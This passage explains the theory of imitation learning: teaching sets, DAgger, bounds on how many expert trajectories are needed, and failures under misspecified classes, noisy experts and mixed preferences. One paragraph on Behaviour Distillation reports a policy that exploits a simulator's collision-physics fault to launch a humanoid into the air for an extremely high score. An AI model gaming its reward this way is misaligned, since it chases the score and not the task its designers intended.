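The two demonstrations needn't be close to the threshold. Demonstrating fast at 40 metres and slow at 100 would also give the SVM a threshold of 70. A robot with a different inductive bias could match both demonstrations and slow down at 41 metres or at 99, so the same demonstrations would narrow down its threshold very little.

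Adding a correct demonstration can also make a teaching set of this kind fail. If the operator also demonstrates going fast at 60 metres, the midpoint moves to 80, and the robot now goes fast for ten metres where the operator would go slow. This can't happen with a teaching set in Goldman and Kearns's sense, because such a set leaves only the target policy, and a further correct demonstration never rules that policy out.

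Liu and Zhu extend the result to any number of dimensions. Two examples teach an SVM or a logistic regression any linear boundary, and one is enough if the boundary has to pass through the origin. Their teacher may construct any example, whereas the teacher in the diamond game has to pick an existing board. The robot's behaviour depends only on the boundary, but a teacher who also wants the learner to end up with particular weights may need more examples. An SVM whose boundary passes through the origin needs λ‖w‖² examples, rounded up, where λ measures how strongly the training procedure penalises large weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With λ = 1 and ‖w‖² = 10, teaching the weights takes ten examples instead of the one needed for the boundary.

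*Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner's bias more generally, as an order of preference over the policies in the class. The learner picks the highest-ranked policy that fits the demonstrations, so the teacher has to rule out only the policies that rank above the target or are not ranked against it. Suppose the robot prefers to slow down as early as the demonstrations permit. A single demonstration, fast at 70 metres, then teaches the threshold exactly, because it rules out every policy that slows down earlier than the target and the robot ranks those that slow down later below it. For flat boundaries in a space of any dimension, the paper proves that with a suitable order of preference the teacher never needs more than six examples.

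The same idea works for the class with at most one slow section. If the robot prefers "always fast" to every other policy, the teacher needs no demonstrations to teach "always fast" and one to teach any of the others, so the worst case falls from 20 to 1. But with no demonstrations, the robot would run at full speed through 20 sections that nobody had shown it. The teacher has to be right about the robot's preference, because the data contain no evidence for it.

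Gao and colleagues use a test proposed by Goldman and Mathias to answer the objection that an agreed order of preference is only another code. The test requires that once a dataset has led the learner to a policy, adding more demonstrations of that policy does not change the result. Preference-based teaching passes, but the SVM fails, as the demonstration at 60 metres showed. Simon and Telle report that the test is now in dispute, since some recent papers argue that it is unnatural in certain applications.

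All these teachers prepare the whole dataset in advance. Chen and colleagues prove that a teacher who watches the learner and adapts needs just as many demonstrations if the learner picks arbitrarily from the version space or has a fixed order of preference. In both cases, the teacher must rule out the same policies whichever policy the learner currently holds.

Adapting can help when the learner's preferences depend on its current policy, as when it makes the smallest change that fits the new example, and several changes are equally attractive. The teacher then benefits from seeing which change the learner made. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the learner has to find one or two rectangles on a grid. A teacher who can't watch the learner needs more examples than one who can, by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of cells in the learner's first guess. Mansouri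 and colleagues later put these models into a common framework, in which the earlier versions of the teaching dimension correspond to different kinds of preference.

### Synthetic demonstrations for neural networks

For a neural network, nobody can write down the order of preference that training produces, so a teacher can't derive a small dataset from it but can still search for one by trial and error. *Behaviour Distillation* (Lupu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. The method starts with a few state-action pairs, which need not come from an expert, and the states need not occur in the task. It makes many slightly altered copies of this dataset (2,048 in the main experiments), trains a neural network on each copy by behaviour cloning, and records the total reward each network earns when it acts in the task. It then shifts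 the dataset toward the alterations that earned more reward, and repeats the process thousands of times.

For eight simulated robot tasks, the resulting datasets had only 64 pairs, and Lupu and colleagues report competitive performance with as few as four. In a task where a cart balances a pole, two pairs were enough to teach the cart to move left if the pole leans left and right if it leans right. But four pairs were too few for a humanoid robot, which scored 1,013 points, about what a robot gets for standing still without falling over.

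Lupu and colleagues selected these datasets for the reward the trained network earns, whichever policy it learns, so they are not teaching sets in Goldman and Kearns's sense. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, their method found a dataset that reliably produced a policy that exploited a fault in the simulator's collision physics. The policy launched the robot into the air for an extremely high score, but no sensible teacher would have chosen it as the target.

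Many other policies would fit 64 pairs just as well, so the result depends on how training selects among them. Lupu and colleagues tested this by evolving some datasets with networks that all started from the same random weights, and others with networks that started from fresh random weights each time. The fixed start led to higher rewards for networks with those starting weights, but the varied start produced datasets that worked better for other networks.

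The test of how well the datasets carried over to other networks used 64 pairs for the hopping robot, evolved for networks with layers 512 units wide. Networks of seven widths were trained on these pairs, with 50 combinations of learning rate and training length for each width. The dataset with varied starts gave good results across the widths and was clearly more robust than the one with a fixed start.

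However, the comparison includes only the better half of each group of 50, because Lupu and colleagues discarded the 25 worst networks at every width. This is reasonable for a teacher who can try several settings and keep the best. But a teaching set has to work for every consistent learner, and the discarded networks are the ones that would show how badly it can fail. The experiment also varied only the width and training settings of one kind of network, so it is evidence that a small dataset can suit many similar learners, but weaker evidence about networks with a different design.

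A network trained on the pairs for two humanoid tasks together did as well as networks trained on each separately, but a combined network for the hopping robot and a running one reached only about half the performance of separate networks. Lupu and colleagues had not tuned the combined network, so better settings might close the gap. Under the version-space theory, combining two teaching sets cannot weaken either, provided some policy in the class fits both.

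### What the teacher has to know

These results count only the demonstrations that the learner receives, and the teacher's work can be far greater. TIE finds the two boards of the diamond game by computing difference vectors for all 15,624 boards, so the teacher must know the correct move on every one. This is easy for a game with a simple rule. An operator who can steer a robot well but can't say in advance what they would do in each situation couldn't supply the correct actions. Someone who could supply them for every state might also be able to program the policy directly, though a teaching set would still be useful for training many learners or learners that accept only examples.

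The teacher must also know the learner's features. Suppose the teacher believes that the learner in the diamond game sees only slot numbers and edges, but the learner also sees colour. If the chosen square in each demonstration is red and every other diamond is blue, a learner that picks red diamonds matches both boards. The teacher would need further demonstrations to rule this learner out, but wouldn't know they were needed. If the learner's features can't express the target policy, no teaching set exists.

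Some states may be impossible or unsafe to show. Bharti and colleagues assume that their teacher can present any state, but acknowledge that in practice the teacher may have to steer through the environment to reach it. The operator can pour water on a corridor floor, but can't arrange a near-collision with a forklift just to record the correct reaction. If the only state that covers some extreme ray can't be shown, no number of other demonstrations can single out the target.

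Even a teacher with all this knowledge may need infinitely many demonstrations. This happens with linear policies if the set of states is infinite and the cone has infinitely many extreme rays. It can also happen if the expert is stochastic, like the operator at the canteen door, whose recordings could not strictly rule out other stochastic policies. TIE avoids the second problem by teaching only deterministic policies. (Teaching a reward function, from which the learner works out its own policy, is a separate problem.)

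Engineers can use the teaching dimension as a lower limit on the number of demonstrations needed, even when nobody has this knowledge. Any dataset that leaves a single policy is by definition a teaching set for that policy, whether a teacher chose the demonstrations or an operator produced them during ordinary work. But meeting the limit doesn't guarantee that only one policy is left, as the 2,000 demonstrations from the dry week showed.

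## How many randomly drawn expert trajectories are enough

When an operator records ordinary deliveries, chance and the operator's driving determine which states end up in the data. Separate deliveries are independent, unlike the steps within a delivery, so theorists usually count whole trajectories. They ask how many trajectories, n, the learner needs before its regret is probably small.

### One mistake can cost the rest of the episode

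A learner that rarely errs on the states the expert visits can still do badly. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that supervised learning assumes the same distribution of states in training and in use, whereas an imitation learner's actions affect which states it meets next. This leads to the problem of compounding error, in which one wrong action can take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to act wrongly again.

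Suppose the delivery robot can earn up to one point at each of H steps. Let ε be the probability that it would act differently from the operator, averaged over the steps of the operator's own deliveries. The probability of at least one difference in a delivery is then at most Hε, since it can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps. A delivery with a difference costs at most H points, which is all the robot could have earned. Therefore

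regret ≤ Hε × H = εH².

Rajaraman and colleagues explain informally why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Their learner makes its first mistake with probability ε at each step and earns nothing from then on. With ε = 0.001, it loses 0.21 points on average over 20 steps and 18.8 points over 200. Making the episode ten times longer increases the loss about 90 times, because a longer episode offers more chances for a first mistake and leaves more reward to lose after it. If each mistake lost only the reward for its own step, the losses would be 0.02 and 0.2.

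Errors can also compound when the learner only predicts a sequence. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item from the one before. If the learner errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items when the learner uses its own previous outputs instead.

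### Asking about the states that the learner reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round, the expert acts and the learner trains on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning. In each later round, the learner acts, and the expert says what they would have done in the states it reached. The learner adds these answers to its dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. The final policy is the one from any round that performs best in validation.

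How much this helps depends on whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let μ be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes every step after it. If a mistake loses the robot one point and the operator could then continue as normal, μ is 1. If it sends the robot down a staircase, μ can be as large as H.

A short argument connects μ to the regret. Start with a delivery in which the operator takes every step, then hand over one step at a time to the robot, beginning with the first. Each handover lowers the expected reward by at most μ times the probability that the robot acts differently from the operator at that step. After H handovers the robot is in control throughout, so

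regret ≤ μHε.

Here ε is the robot's error rate in the states it reaches itself, which is why the expert has to label those states. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds at least one of the trained policies satisfies a bound of this form, plus a constant. The ε in their bound is the loss of the best single policy in the class on all the states that the trained policies reached, so it is small only if one policy can fit the expert's labels across those states.

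*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares small environments that differ in how quickly the expert can recover. If recovery takes k steps, DAgger's loss is of order kHε. Behaviour cloning's loss can still be of order H²ε, even when k = 1, because its data may not include the recovery step. If recovery is impossible, every method's loss can be of order H²ε.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game where a kart drives at a fixed speed around a track floating in space. A human expert supplied the steering. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 demonstrations. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because most were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

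In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance. The cloned player often got stuck right next to an obstacle, where the expert had never been, and more expert data did not help. DAgger's players got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states, and later players learned to get out of them. These later players travelled about 3,000 units per stage on average, in stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

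These results do not show whether cloning fails under realizability, because the policy class almost certainly did not contain the expert's policy. In both games the learner chose its actions with linear functions of image features, while the expert was a person or a program that could read the game's internal state.

### Counting the states that the data miss

The εH² bound takes the error rate ε as given, so it doesn't determine how many trajectories are enough. Rajaraman and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example assumes that the learner errs with probability ε. But behaviour cloning would have zero regret in that example after a single expert trajectory.

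Rajaraman and colleagues therefore start from the data, using a learner with a separate lookup table for each step. The learner can go fast in a state at step 3 and slow in the same state at step 4. With |S| states and H steps, the tables have |S|H entries. If the expert is deterministic, each recorded step gives the correct action for one entry, so the learner can make a mistake only when it reaches a state at a step where the data has no example.

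Suppose the expert is in a certain state at a certain step with probability p. All n trajectories miss this entry with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the average chance that a new delivery runs into a gap. This number is small for common states, which the data almost certainly contain, and for very rare ones, which a new delivery is unlikely to reach. Even in between, it never exceeds about 0.37/n. Adding up all |S|H entries and allowing a loss of H for every delivery that meets a gap gives

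average regret ≤ 0.37 × |S|H²/n.

Rajaraman and colleagues give the bound only to order |S|H²/n, which shows how the number of trajectories needed grows with |S| and H. Working out the actual number also requires a constant, such as the 0.37 in this calculation. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, because one demonstration fills an entry however many other actions the expert could have taken.

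They also prove that no learner can improve on this order in the worst case. In an example of such a task, the robot is usually in a common state, but each of many rare states comes up with probability 1/n at every step. For any given step, the data have no example of a particular rare state about 37% of the time. If the robot meets a rare state at a step for which the data have no example of it, it has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to a dead end where it earns nothing more. The average number of these gaps it meets per episode is proportional to |S|H/n, and each wrong guess loses the reward from about half the episode on average, so the regret is again of order |S|H²/n.

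The lower bound still holds if the learner can act for n episodes itself and ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches, because it can't ask about rare states that never come up in those episodes. DAgger therefore has no advantage over behaviour cloning in the worst case, even though it did much better in the two games.

In the dead-end example, one mistake can lose the reward from almost the whole episode, so μ is close to H. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), later work showed that DAgger's regret is of order μ|S|H/n when mistakes are recoverable. This is better than the worst case by a factor of H when μ = 1, but the advantage disappears when μ = H.

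### Knowing how the environment responds

A learner can also do better if it is given the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities of each starting state and each transition. An accurate simulator of the corridor would supply these. The robot still wouldn't have the operator's action for a state missing from the demonstrations, but it could work out where each of its own actions would lead and choose one that returns it to states the demonstrations cover.

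Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the trajectories in half. The learner copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert reaches each state and takes each action after passing through a state that the first half missed. Since the learner knows the dynamics, it can compute the same frequencies for any policy it might adopt, and it picks the policy whose frequencies are closest to the estimates.

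With a deterministic expert, this method's regret is of order |S|H^(3/2)/n, a factor of √H better than the earlier bound. For a horizon of 50 steps, that is a factor of about seven if the hidden constants are similar. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) prove that the algorithm is computationally efficient and give a lower bound with the same power of H.

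All the deterministic policies in the version space have the same likelihood, so likelihood alone would not achieve this improvement. MIMIC-MD chooses among them using the frequencies from the second half of the demonstrations.

### Scoring whole trajectories

Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound applies to policy tables that can change at every step. Most engineers train a single policy for the whole episode, which is the case Foster and colleagues mainly analyse. Their learner minimises the logarithmic loss, so it chooses the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

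They measure the difference between two policies with the squared Hellinger distance. Write P(τ) and Q(τ) for the probabilities that the two policies, acting in the same environment, produce the trajectory τ. The squared distance is a sum over all trajectories:

D² = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

The squared Hellinger distance between two policies' trajectory distributions is 0 if they assign every trajectory the same probability and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. For example, on a one-step trip past a canteen, the squared distance between a robot that slows down 30% of the time and one that slows down 50% of the time is 0.042.

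A candidate policy that is far from the expert is unlikely to match or beat the expert's likelihood on the demonstrations. For one random expert trajectory, the square root of the ratio of its probability under the candidate to its probability under the expert has an average of exactly 1 − D²/2, where D is the Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions. For n independent trajectories, the product of these square roots has an average of (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The candidate matches or beats the expert's likelihood only if this product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most the product's average.

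Adding this probability over all the distant policies, as in the calculation of how long a wrong policy survives in the version space, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the selected policy satisfies

D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

This step depends on realizability, meaning that the expert's policy is in the class. Because the learner could have chosen the expert's policy, the policy it selects must be at least as likely.

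If the expert is deterministic, the probability q that the learner departs from the expert at least once in an episode is at most D². The regret is at most R × q, where R is the range of the total reward, so a bound follows. The one that Foster and colleagues state has a larger constant than these steps require:

regret ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The horizon doesn't appear in this formula. A bound based on the error rate per step has to include it, because errors at the same rate can be spread over many episodes or concentrated in a few. If the robot errs in 1% of the steps in a 20-step corridor, it might make one mistake in 20% of deliveries or 20 mistakes in 1% of them. The probability that a delivery contains a mistake is 20 times larger in the first case. The Hellinger distance between whole trajectories limits that probability directly, so Foster and colleagues don't have to assume that the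 errors are spread over as many episodes as possible.

### A task with 100 states

Take a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, in which each step earns up to one point, so H = R = 50. If the learner uses the same lookup table at every step, the policy class Π contains 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. With δ = 0.05, ln(2|Π|/δ) is 142.3. To guarantee a regret of at most 1 point out of 50 with 95% confidence, the formula requires 8 × 50 × 142.3, or about 57,000, trajectories.

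If the learner has a separate table for each step, the class contains 4⁵⁰⁰⁰ policies, and ln|Π| is 50 times larger. Foster and colleagues' bound then also grows with H², because R equals H and ln|Π| is proportional to H. The second factor of H disappears if the learner uses the same policy at every step, since a demonstration at step 3 also shows it what to do in the same state at step 40.

Counting missing entries leads to the same conclusion. A shared table has |S| entries to fill instead of |S|H, so the average regret is at most 0.37 × |S|H/n. The table below gives the number of trajectories each method needs for a regret of 1.

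| Policy class | Horizon (H = R) | Foster and colleagues' bound, 95% confidence | Counting missing entries, average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table for all steps | 50 | 57,000 | 1,800 |
| One table for all steps | 500 | 570,000 | 18,000 |
| A separate table for each step | 50 | 2.8 million | 92,000 |
| A separate table for each step | 500 | 277 million | 9.2 million |

When the horizon grows tenfold, the number of trajectories required grows tenfold with a shared table and a hundredfold with separate ones. With a shared table, the growth comes only from the larger total reward, which is why *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) writes the bound for rewards at every step as H × ln|Π|/n. If the robot instead received a single reward of up to 50 points at the end of the episode, the 57,000 trajectories would be enough at any horizon. They would also be enough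 at 500 steps with R = 500 if the engineers accepted a regret of 10, which is still 2% of the maximum.

The guarantee requires 57,000 trajectories, but the robot may need far fewer. The derivation above has a factor of 2 where Foster and colleagues have 8, which reduces the number to about 14,000. The last column is smaller still because its bound uses the independence of the lookup table's entries, while the other bound uses only the number of policies in the class. The last column's bound also limits only the average regret over many possible datasets, so an unlucky dataset could lead to higher regret.

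No method can remove the factor R/n in general. Suppose one delivery in a thousand starts at a locked door, the class contains two policies that differ only there, and the wrong choice loses the whole reward R. After 1,000 recorded deliveries, there is still a 37% chance that none of them shows the door. If the robot guesses whenever the door is missing from the recordings, its average regret is about 0.18 × R/n. An interactive learner could ask about the door only if it came up during the learner's own deliveries. Foster and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, so in the worst case no interactive method can improve on behaviour cloning by more than a constant factor in the number of trajectories.

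Their experiments tested whether regret stays level as the horizon grows. They used the logarithmic loss to train policies to control Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and to play the Atari game BeamRider. They varied both the number of expert trajectories and the horizon, and rescaled the reward so that its range stayed the same. For the same number of trajectories, regret did not depend on the horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly as the horizon grew in BeamRider.

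This agrees with the theory, but when trajectories are three times as long, the same number of them contains three times as many recorded actions. A learner that shares one policy across all steps can use this extra data to offset the extra chances of a mistake. The experiments therefore don't show that the same number of recorded actions would be enough for a longer task.

### Experts whose actions vary

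A stochastic expert is harder to copy. The learner's regret is always at most R times the total variation distance between its trajectories and the expert's, and this distance is at most D. But the data limit D², so the guarantee for D contains a square root:

regret ≤ R × √(2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n).

With a stochastic expert, halving the regret takes four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. For a class of 4¹⁰⁰ stochastic policies with R = 50, reducing the regret to 1 takes about 708,000 trajectories, compared with 14,000 by the same derivation for a deterministic expert.

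The canteen door example shows why the rate is slower. Suppose one policy in the class slows down 45% of the time and another 55% of the time. The number of slow trips in 100 typically varies by about five from one set of recordings to the next, so the learner can easily choose the wrong policy. If the reward is R for slowing down and 0 otherwise, choosing the 45% policy instead of the 55% one loses 0.1 × R in expected reward. In general, a learner with n recordings can't reliably detect differences in frequency much smaller than 1/√n, so for some reward functions its regret will be of order R/√n.

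Yet Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for lookup tables the average regret is of order |S|H² × ln(n)/n even if the expert is stochastic. The two results are compatible because a lookup table can reproduce any frequency it observes. The robot will slow down slightly too often after training on some datasets and not often enough after others, but its average frequency across datasets is correct, so the gains and losses in reward cancel. After training on any one dataset, its frequency may still be off by several percentage points. The cancellation also fails if the policy class contains only the 45% and 55% policies, because the robot can then err in only one direction. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) accordingly calls the fast rate an artefact of the tabular setting.

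That paper compares cloning with a method in which the learner practises in the environment without querying the expert, adjusting its policy until no reward function in a given class scores the expert much higher than the learner. For cloning, how the number of trajectories needed scales with regret depends on whether the expert is random. For the other method, it depends on whether the environment is random. With a deterministic expert in a random environment, cloning needs a number of trajectories proportional to 1/regret, and the other method needs a number proportional to 1/regret². With a stochastic expert in a deterministic environment, cloning needs 1/regret² and the other method needs 1/regret.

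### When questions to the expert save work

Counting trajectories hides one advantage of asking the expert for labels. A recorded delivery gives the robot 50 labels whether or not it needs them, but an expert answering requests could label just one state per delivery. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count labelled states instead, and prove that interaction then outperforms cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from.

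Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks one question per round. The learner acts for an episode, picks one of the states it reached at random, asks the expert what to do there and updates its policy immediately. For a deterministic expert in the class, after N questions,

regret ≤ μH × (ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ))/N.

In the task with 100 states and a shared table, if one mistake loses at most two points, about 14,500 answers guarantee a regret of at most 1. The 57,000 trajectories in the cloning guarantee contain 2.8 million labelled states. Both numbers are upper limits from different proofs, so their ratio doesn't predict how much work an expert would save.

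Answering a question about an isolated state may also take more effort than recording one more step of ordinary driving. If it takes C times as much, asking is still better by Li and Zhang's comparison as long as C is well below R/μ, which is 25 here. An operator who has to stop, study a camera image and imagine being at the controls might need more than 25 times the effort, but one who can correct the robot with a joystick probably won't.

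Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robot tasks, with 1,000 steps per episode and with trained neural networks as the experts. On several tasks, it matched or surpassed cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Halving the number of labels is worthwhile, but it is a much smaller saving than one might expect from the bounds.

WARM-STAGGER combines the two kinds of data. It first removes every policy that disagrees with the recorded trajectories, then queries the expert to choose among those that remain. Its guarantee is provably not much worse than that of either source alone, and on one constructed task the combination needs strictly less expert effort than either.

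All these reductions assume that the learner starts with a class of policies that includes the expert's. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that starting instead with a class of reward functions that includes the true one is not enough, even with interaction and episodes of only two steps. Its argument suggests that the learner must also know something about the environment to keep the amount of expert data it needs from growing with the number of states. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) replaces the assumption about the expert with one about the structure of the environment.

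The guarantees for cloning also weaken if the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy, as Rohatgi and colleagues show. The same happens if the expert's feedback is noisy, which is the subject of *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), or if actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can compound exponentially in the continuous case.

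### Two policies that meet the same guarantee

For a deterministic expert, the bound on q also guarantees that in most new episodes from the same environment, the learner will do exactly what the expert would have done at every step. The argument never uses the reward function, so the regret is small for every reward function with the same range, whether or not anyone has specified it.

But all of this concerns states that the expert reaches. Suppose the expert in the task with 100 states visits only 60 of them. Any policy that copies the expert in those 60 states has zero regret, and there are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, ways to choose actions in the other 40. Two such policies satisfy the bound equally well, even if they choose different actions in all 40. A less skilled expert might reach some of the 40 by mistake and demonstrate how to recover, but the demonstrations would also include the mistakes.

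## When the assumptions behind the guarantees fail

The figure of 57,000 trajectories for the task with 100 states assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy, that the recordings show what the expert meant to do, and that the number of possible actions is finite. Engineers often can't meet these conditions, and in some of the cases below even unlimited recordings leave the learner with a poor policy.

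### A class without the expert's policy

Suppose the corridor floor is wet in one delivery out of a hundred, and the operator always goes fast on dry floors and slow on wet ones. The learner can choose between only two policies, and neither is the operator's. The first always matches the operator on dry floors but picks a speed at random in each section of a wet corridor. The second always matches the operator on wet floors but goes slow in 0.5% of dry sections.

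With 20 sections, the guesser departs from the operator in 1% of deliveries and the dawdler in 9.4%. Yet behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss selects the dawdler. The guesser's errors add 0.69 to the loss in each section of a wet delivery, or 0.139 per delivery when averaged over all deliveries. The dawdler's errors add 0.005 in each section of a dry delivery, or 0.099 per delivery on the same average. More recordings only make it more certain that the dawdler has the lower loss.

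The logarithmic loss, like an error rate per step, counts a delivery that goes wrong in all 20 sections 20 times. The mismatch grows with the horizon. In a corridor with 200 sections, the dawdler still has the lower loss but departs from the operator in 63% of deliveries, while the guesser still departs in 1%.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure this effect with an approximation ratio, C. With D again standing for the Hellinger distance from the expert's trajectories, a method has ratio C if it guarantees that

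D²(learner) ≤ C × D²(best policy in the class) + an error that vanishes as the data grow.

With a ratio of 1 and enough data, the learner comes as close to the expert as its class permits. In the example, the dawdler's D² is 4.8 times the guesser's with 20 sections and 39 times with 200. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ratio for the logarithmic loss can grow in proportion to H even if no policy in the class gives any action an extremely low probability. Without that condition, the ratio can be infinite. If the guesser always went fast on wet floors, one wet-floor recording would make its loss infinite, and the learner would choose the dawdler no matter how often the dawdler dawdled.

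Changing the loss helps only partly. Rohatgi and colleagues smooth the logarithmic loss and add a validation step, which keeps the ratio to roughly H. Their method needs the probability the expert gave each action. A developer copying a larger language model can often read off these probabilities, but a human operator can't supply them. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no objective that sums a separate loss for each step can improve on a ratio proportional to H in the worst case.

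The recordings do contain enough information for a constant ratio. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, achieves one but requires a kind of optimisation that is impractical for large models. To find out what faster algorithms can do, Rohatgi and colleagues study simple text generators that compute the probability of each token from fixed features and adjustable weights. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of H/K, rounded up, for any fixed K. With K = 10, the ratio for a 200-token text would be 20. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a ratio that grows much more slowly than every power of H. This leaves open whether one could achieve √H.

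### An expert whose recordings contain errors

A faulty remote control can record and carry out actions that the operator never intended. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* models this by assuming that, at every step, an action drawn from a noise distribution replaces the expert's with probability η. The learner has to match the reward the expert would earn without the noise.

Suppose η is 10%, and any wrong command sends the robot into a side room where the delivery ends. The recordings reach the last of 20 sections in 13.5% of deliveries, but the last of 200 sections in only about one delivery in 1.3 billion. The clean operator always gets there, so the robot has to act correctly in a section that almost never appears in its data. The paper proves that the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^H, even if the learner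 is given η and the noise distribution.

On-policy feedback, in which the expert labels the states the learner itself reaches, as in DAgger, avoids this exponential growth. Once the robot has learned the first 199 sections, it can drive to the last one without the faulty remote control, and at least nine in ten of the operator's answers there will be right. When the noise is known, the number of rounds needed by the paper's algorithm, NAIL, grows only with the square of the horizon.

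If the learner doesn't know the noise level, it may be impossible to work out what the expert does without noise. Suppose one expert always plays action a\*, and noise replaces 28% of its actions with draws from a noise distribution. A second expert plays a\* 80% of the time and otherwise draws from the same noise distribution, and noise replaces 10% of its actions. Each action in the second expert's demonstrations is its own choice of a\* with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and a draw from the noise distribution with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. The first expert produces the same mixture.

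If a\* is "fast" and the noise picks either speed with equal probability, both sets of recordings show the robot going fast 86% of the time. But the first operator meant to go fast every time, and the second only 90% of the time. Asking more questions would not distinguish the two operators, because the answers contain the same mixture as the recordings.

The paper resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the clean expert is deterministic, which excludes the second operator. It also limits the noise. If the noise distribution gives no action a probability above ρ, then at noise level η the intended action appears with probability at least 1 − η and any other action with probability at most ηρ, so the intended action is the most frequent whenever η(1 + ρ) is below 1. With noise split evenly between two speeds, this holds for noise levels below two thirds. With on-policy feedback, the learner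 then identifies a good policy in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the horizon.

In one of the paper's experiments, a small language model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. At each token, its teacher had a 20% chance of making its first error, and after that error it wrote only random tokens. Behaviour cloning learned nothing from more than a million interactions. Neither did standard on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student has sampled, so on-policy feedback was not enough by itself in this task. Two versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. They differed from standard distillation mainly in that the student always wrote its most probable token during training instead of sampling.

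### Many correct answers

An expert may also vary their answers because several are correct. To reproduce this variation, a learner needs a policy class that contains the expert's particular way of choosing, even though any correct answer would do. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes only that the learner has a limited class of reward functions, one of which scores every answer correctly.

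A class of reward functions can be far smaller than a class of policies. Suppose there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each. One reward function can specify all the correct answers, but an expert might use any selection of them for each question. Even if experts choose among their selected answers with equal probability, they could follow about 10³⁰¹ different policies.

Joshi and colleagues prove that maximising likelihood can fail in this setting. Suppose the learner considers two marking schemes for arithmetic questions, a strict one that accepts only correct answers and a lenient one that accepts any number. The demonstrated answers are all correct, so they fit both schemes. A policy that repeats the recorded answers and writes arbitrary numbers for every other question is perfect under the lenient scheme. If each recorded question has only one recorded answer, this policy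 also gives the data the highest possible likelihood. A learner that maximises likelihood over all policies that are perfect under either scheme may therefore output it.

A safer learner would give answers that both schemes accept. The following simplified method extends this idea to any finite class of reward functions that mark answers as right or wrong:

1. Give every reward function a weight of 1.
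2. For each question, choose the answer accepted by reward functions with the greatest total weight.
3. When the expert's answer arrives, discard every reward function that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of every reward function that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.

The learner's answer had at least as much support as the expert's, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds, and the total weight never grows. But the weight of the true reward function doubles whenever the learner answers wrongly. After M wrong answers it is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total. With a million reward functions, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes no matter how many questions it answers, even though nobody tells it which answers were wrong.

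The method of Joshi and colleagues has a similar guarantee. If the expert always answers correctly, the number of demonstrations the method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of reward functions, regardless of how many correct answers each question has. The method needs more demonstrations if the expert sometimes errs.

However, the method treats a complete answer as a single action. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* points out that this means searching through every possible response, which is infeasible for long texts, and that updating a separate weight for each reward function is also infeasible when the class of reward functions is large. A learner with only a class of reward functions may also need to know how the environment responds to its actions, but a learner that generates text already knows this.

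### Experts with different priorities

Recordings often come from several people who want different things. Suppose the robot can take three routes. The kitchen route is quick but bumpy and scores 1 for speed and 0 for care, the carpeted route scores 0 for speed and 1 for care, and the courtyard route scores 5/6 on both. One operator values only speed and always takes the kitchen route, while another values only care and always takes the carpeted route. Each choice is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative improves one score without lowering the other.

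A clone trained on equal numbers of recordings from both operators takes each of their routes half the time. It averages 1/2 for speed and 1/2 for care, so the courtyard route would score a third of a point higher on both. Unlimited recordings would not change this, because neither operator ever takes that route. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) proves that in sequential tasks too, another policy can beat a clone trained on pooled data on every objective by a third of the largest possible total reward.

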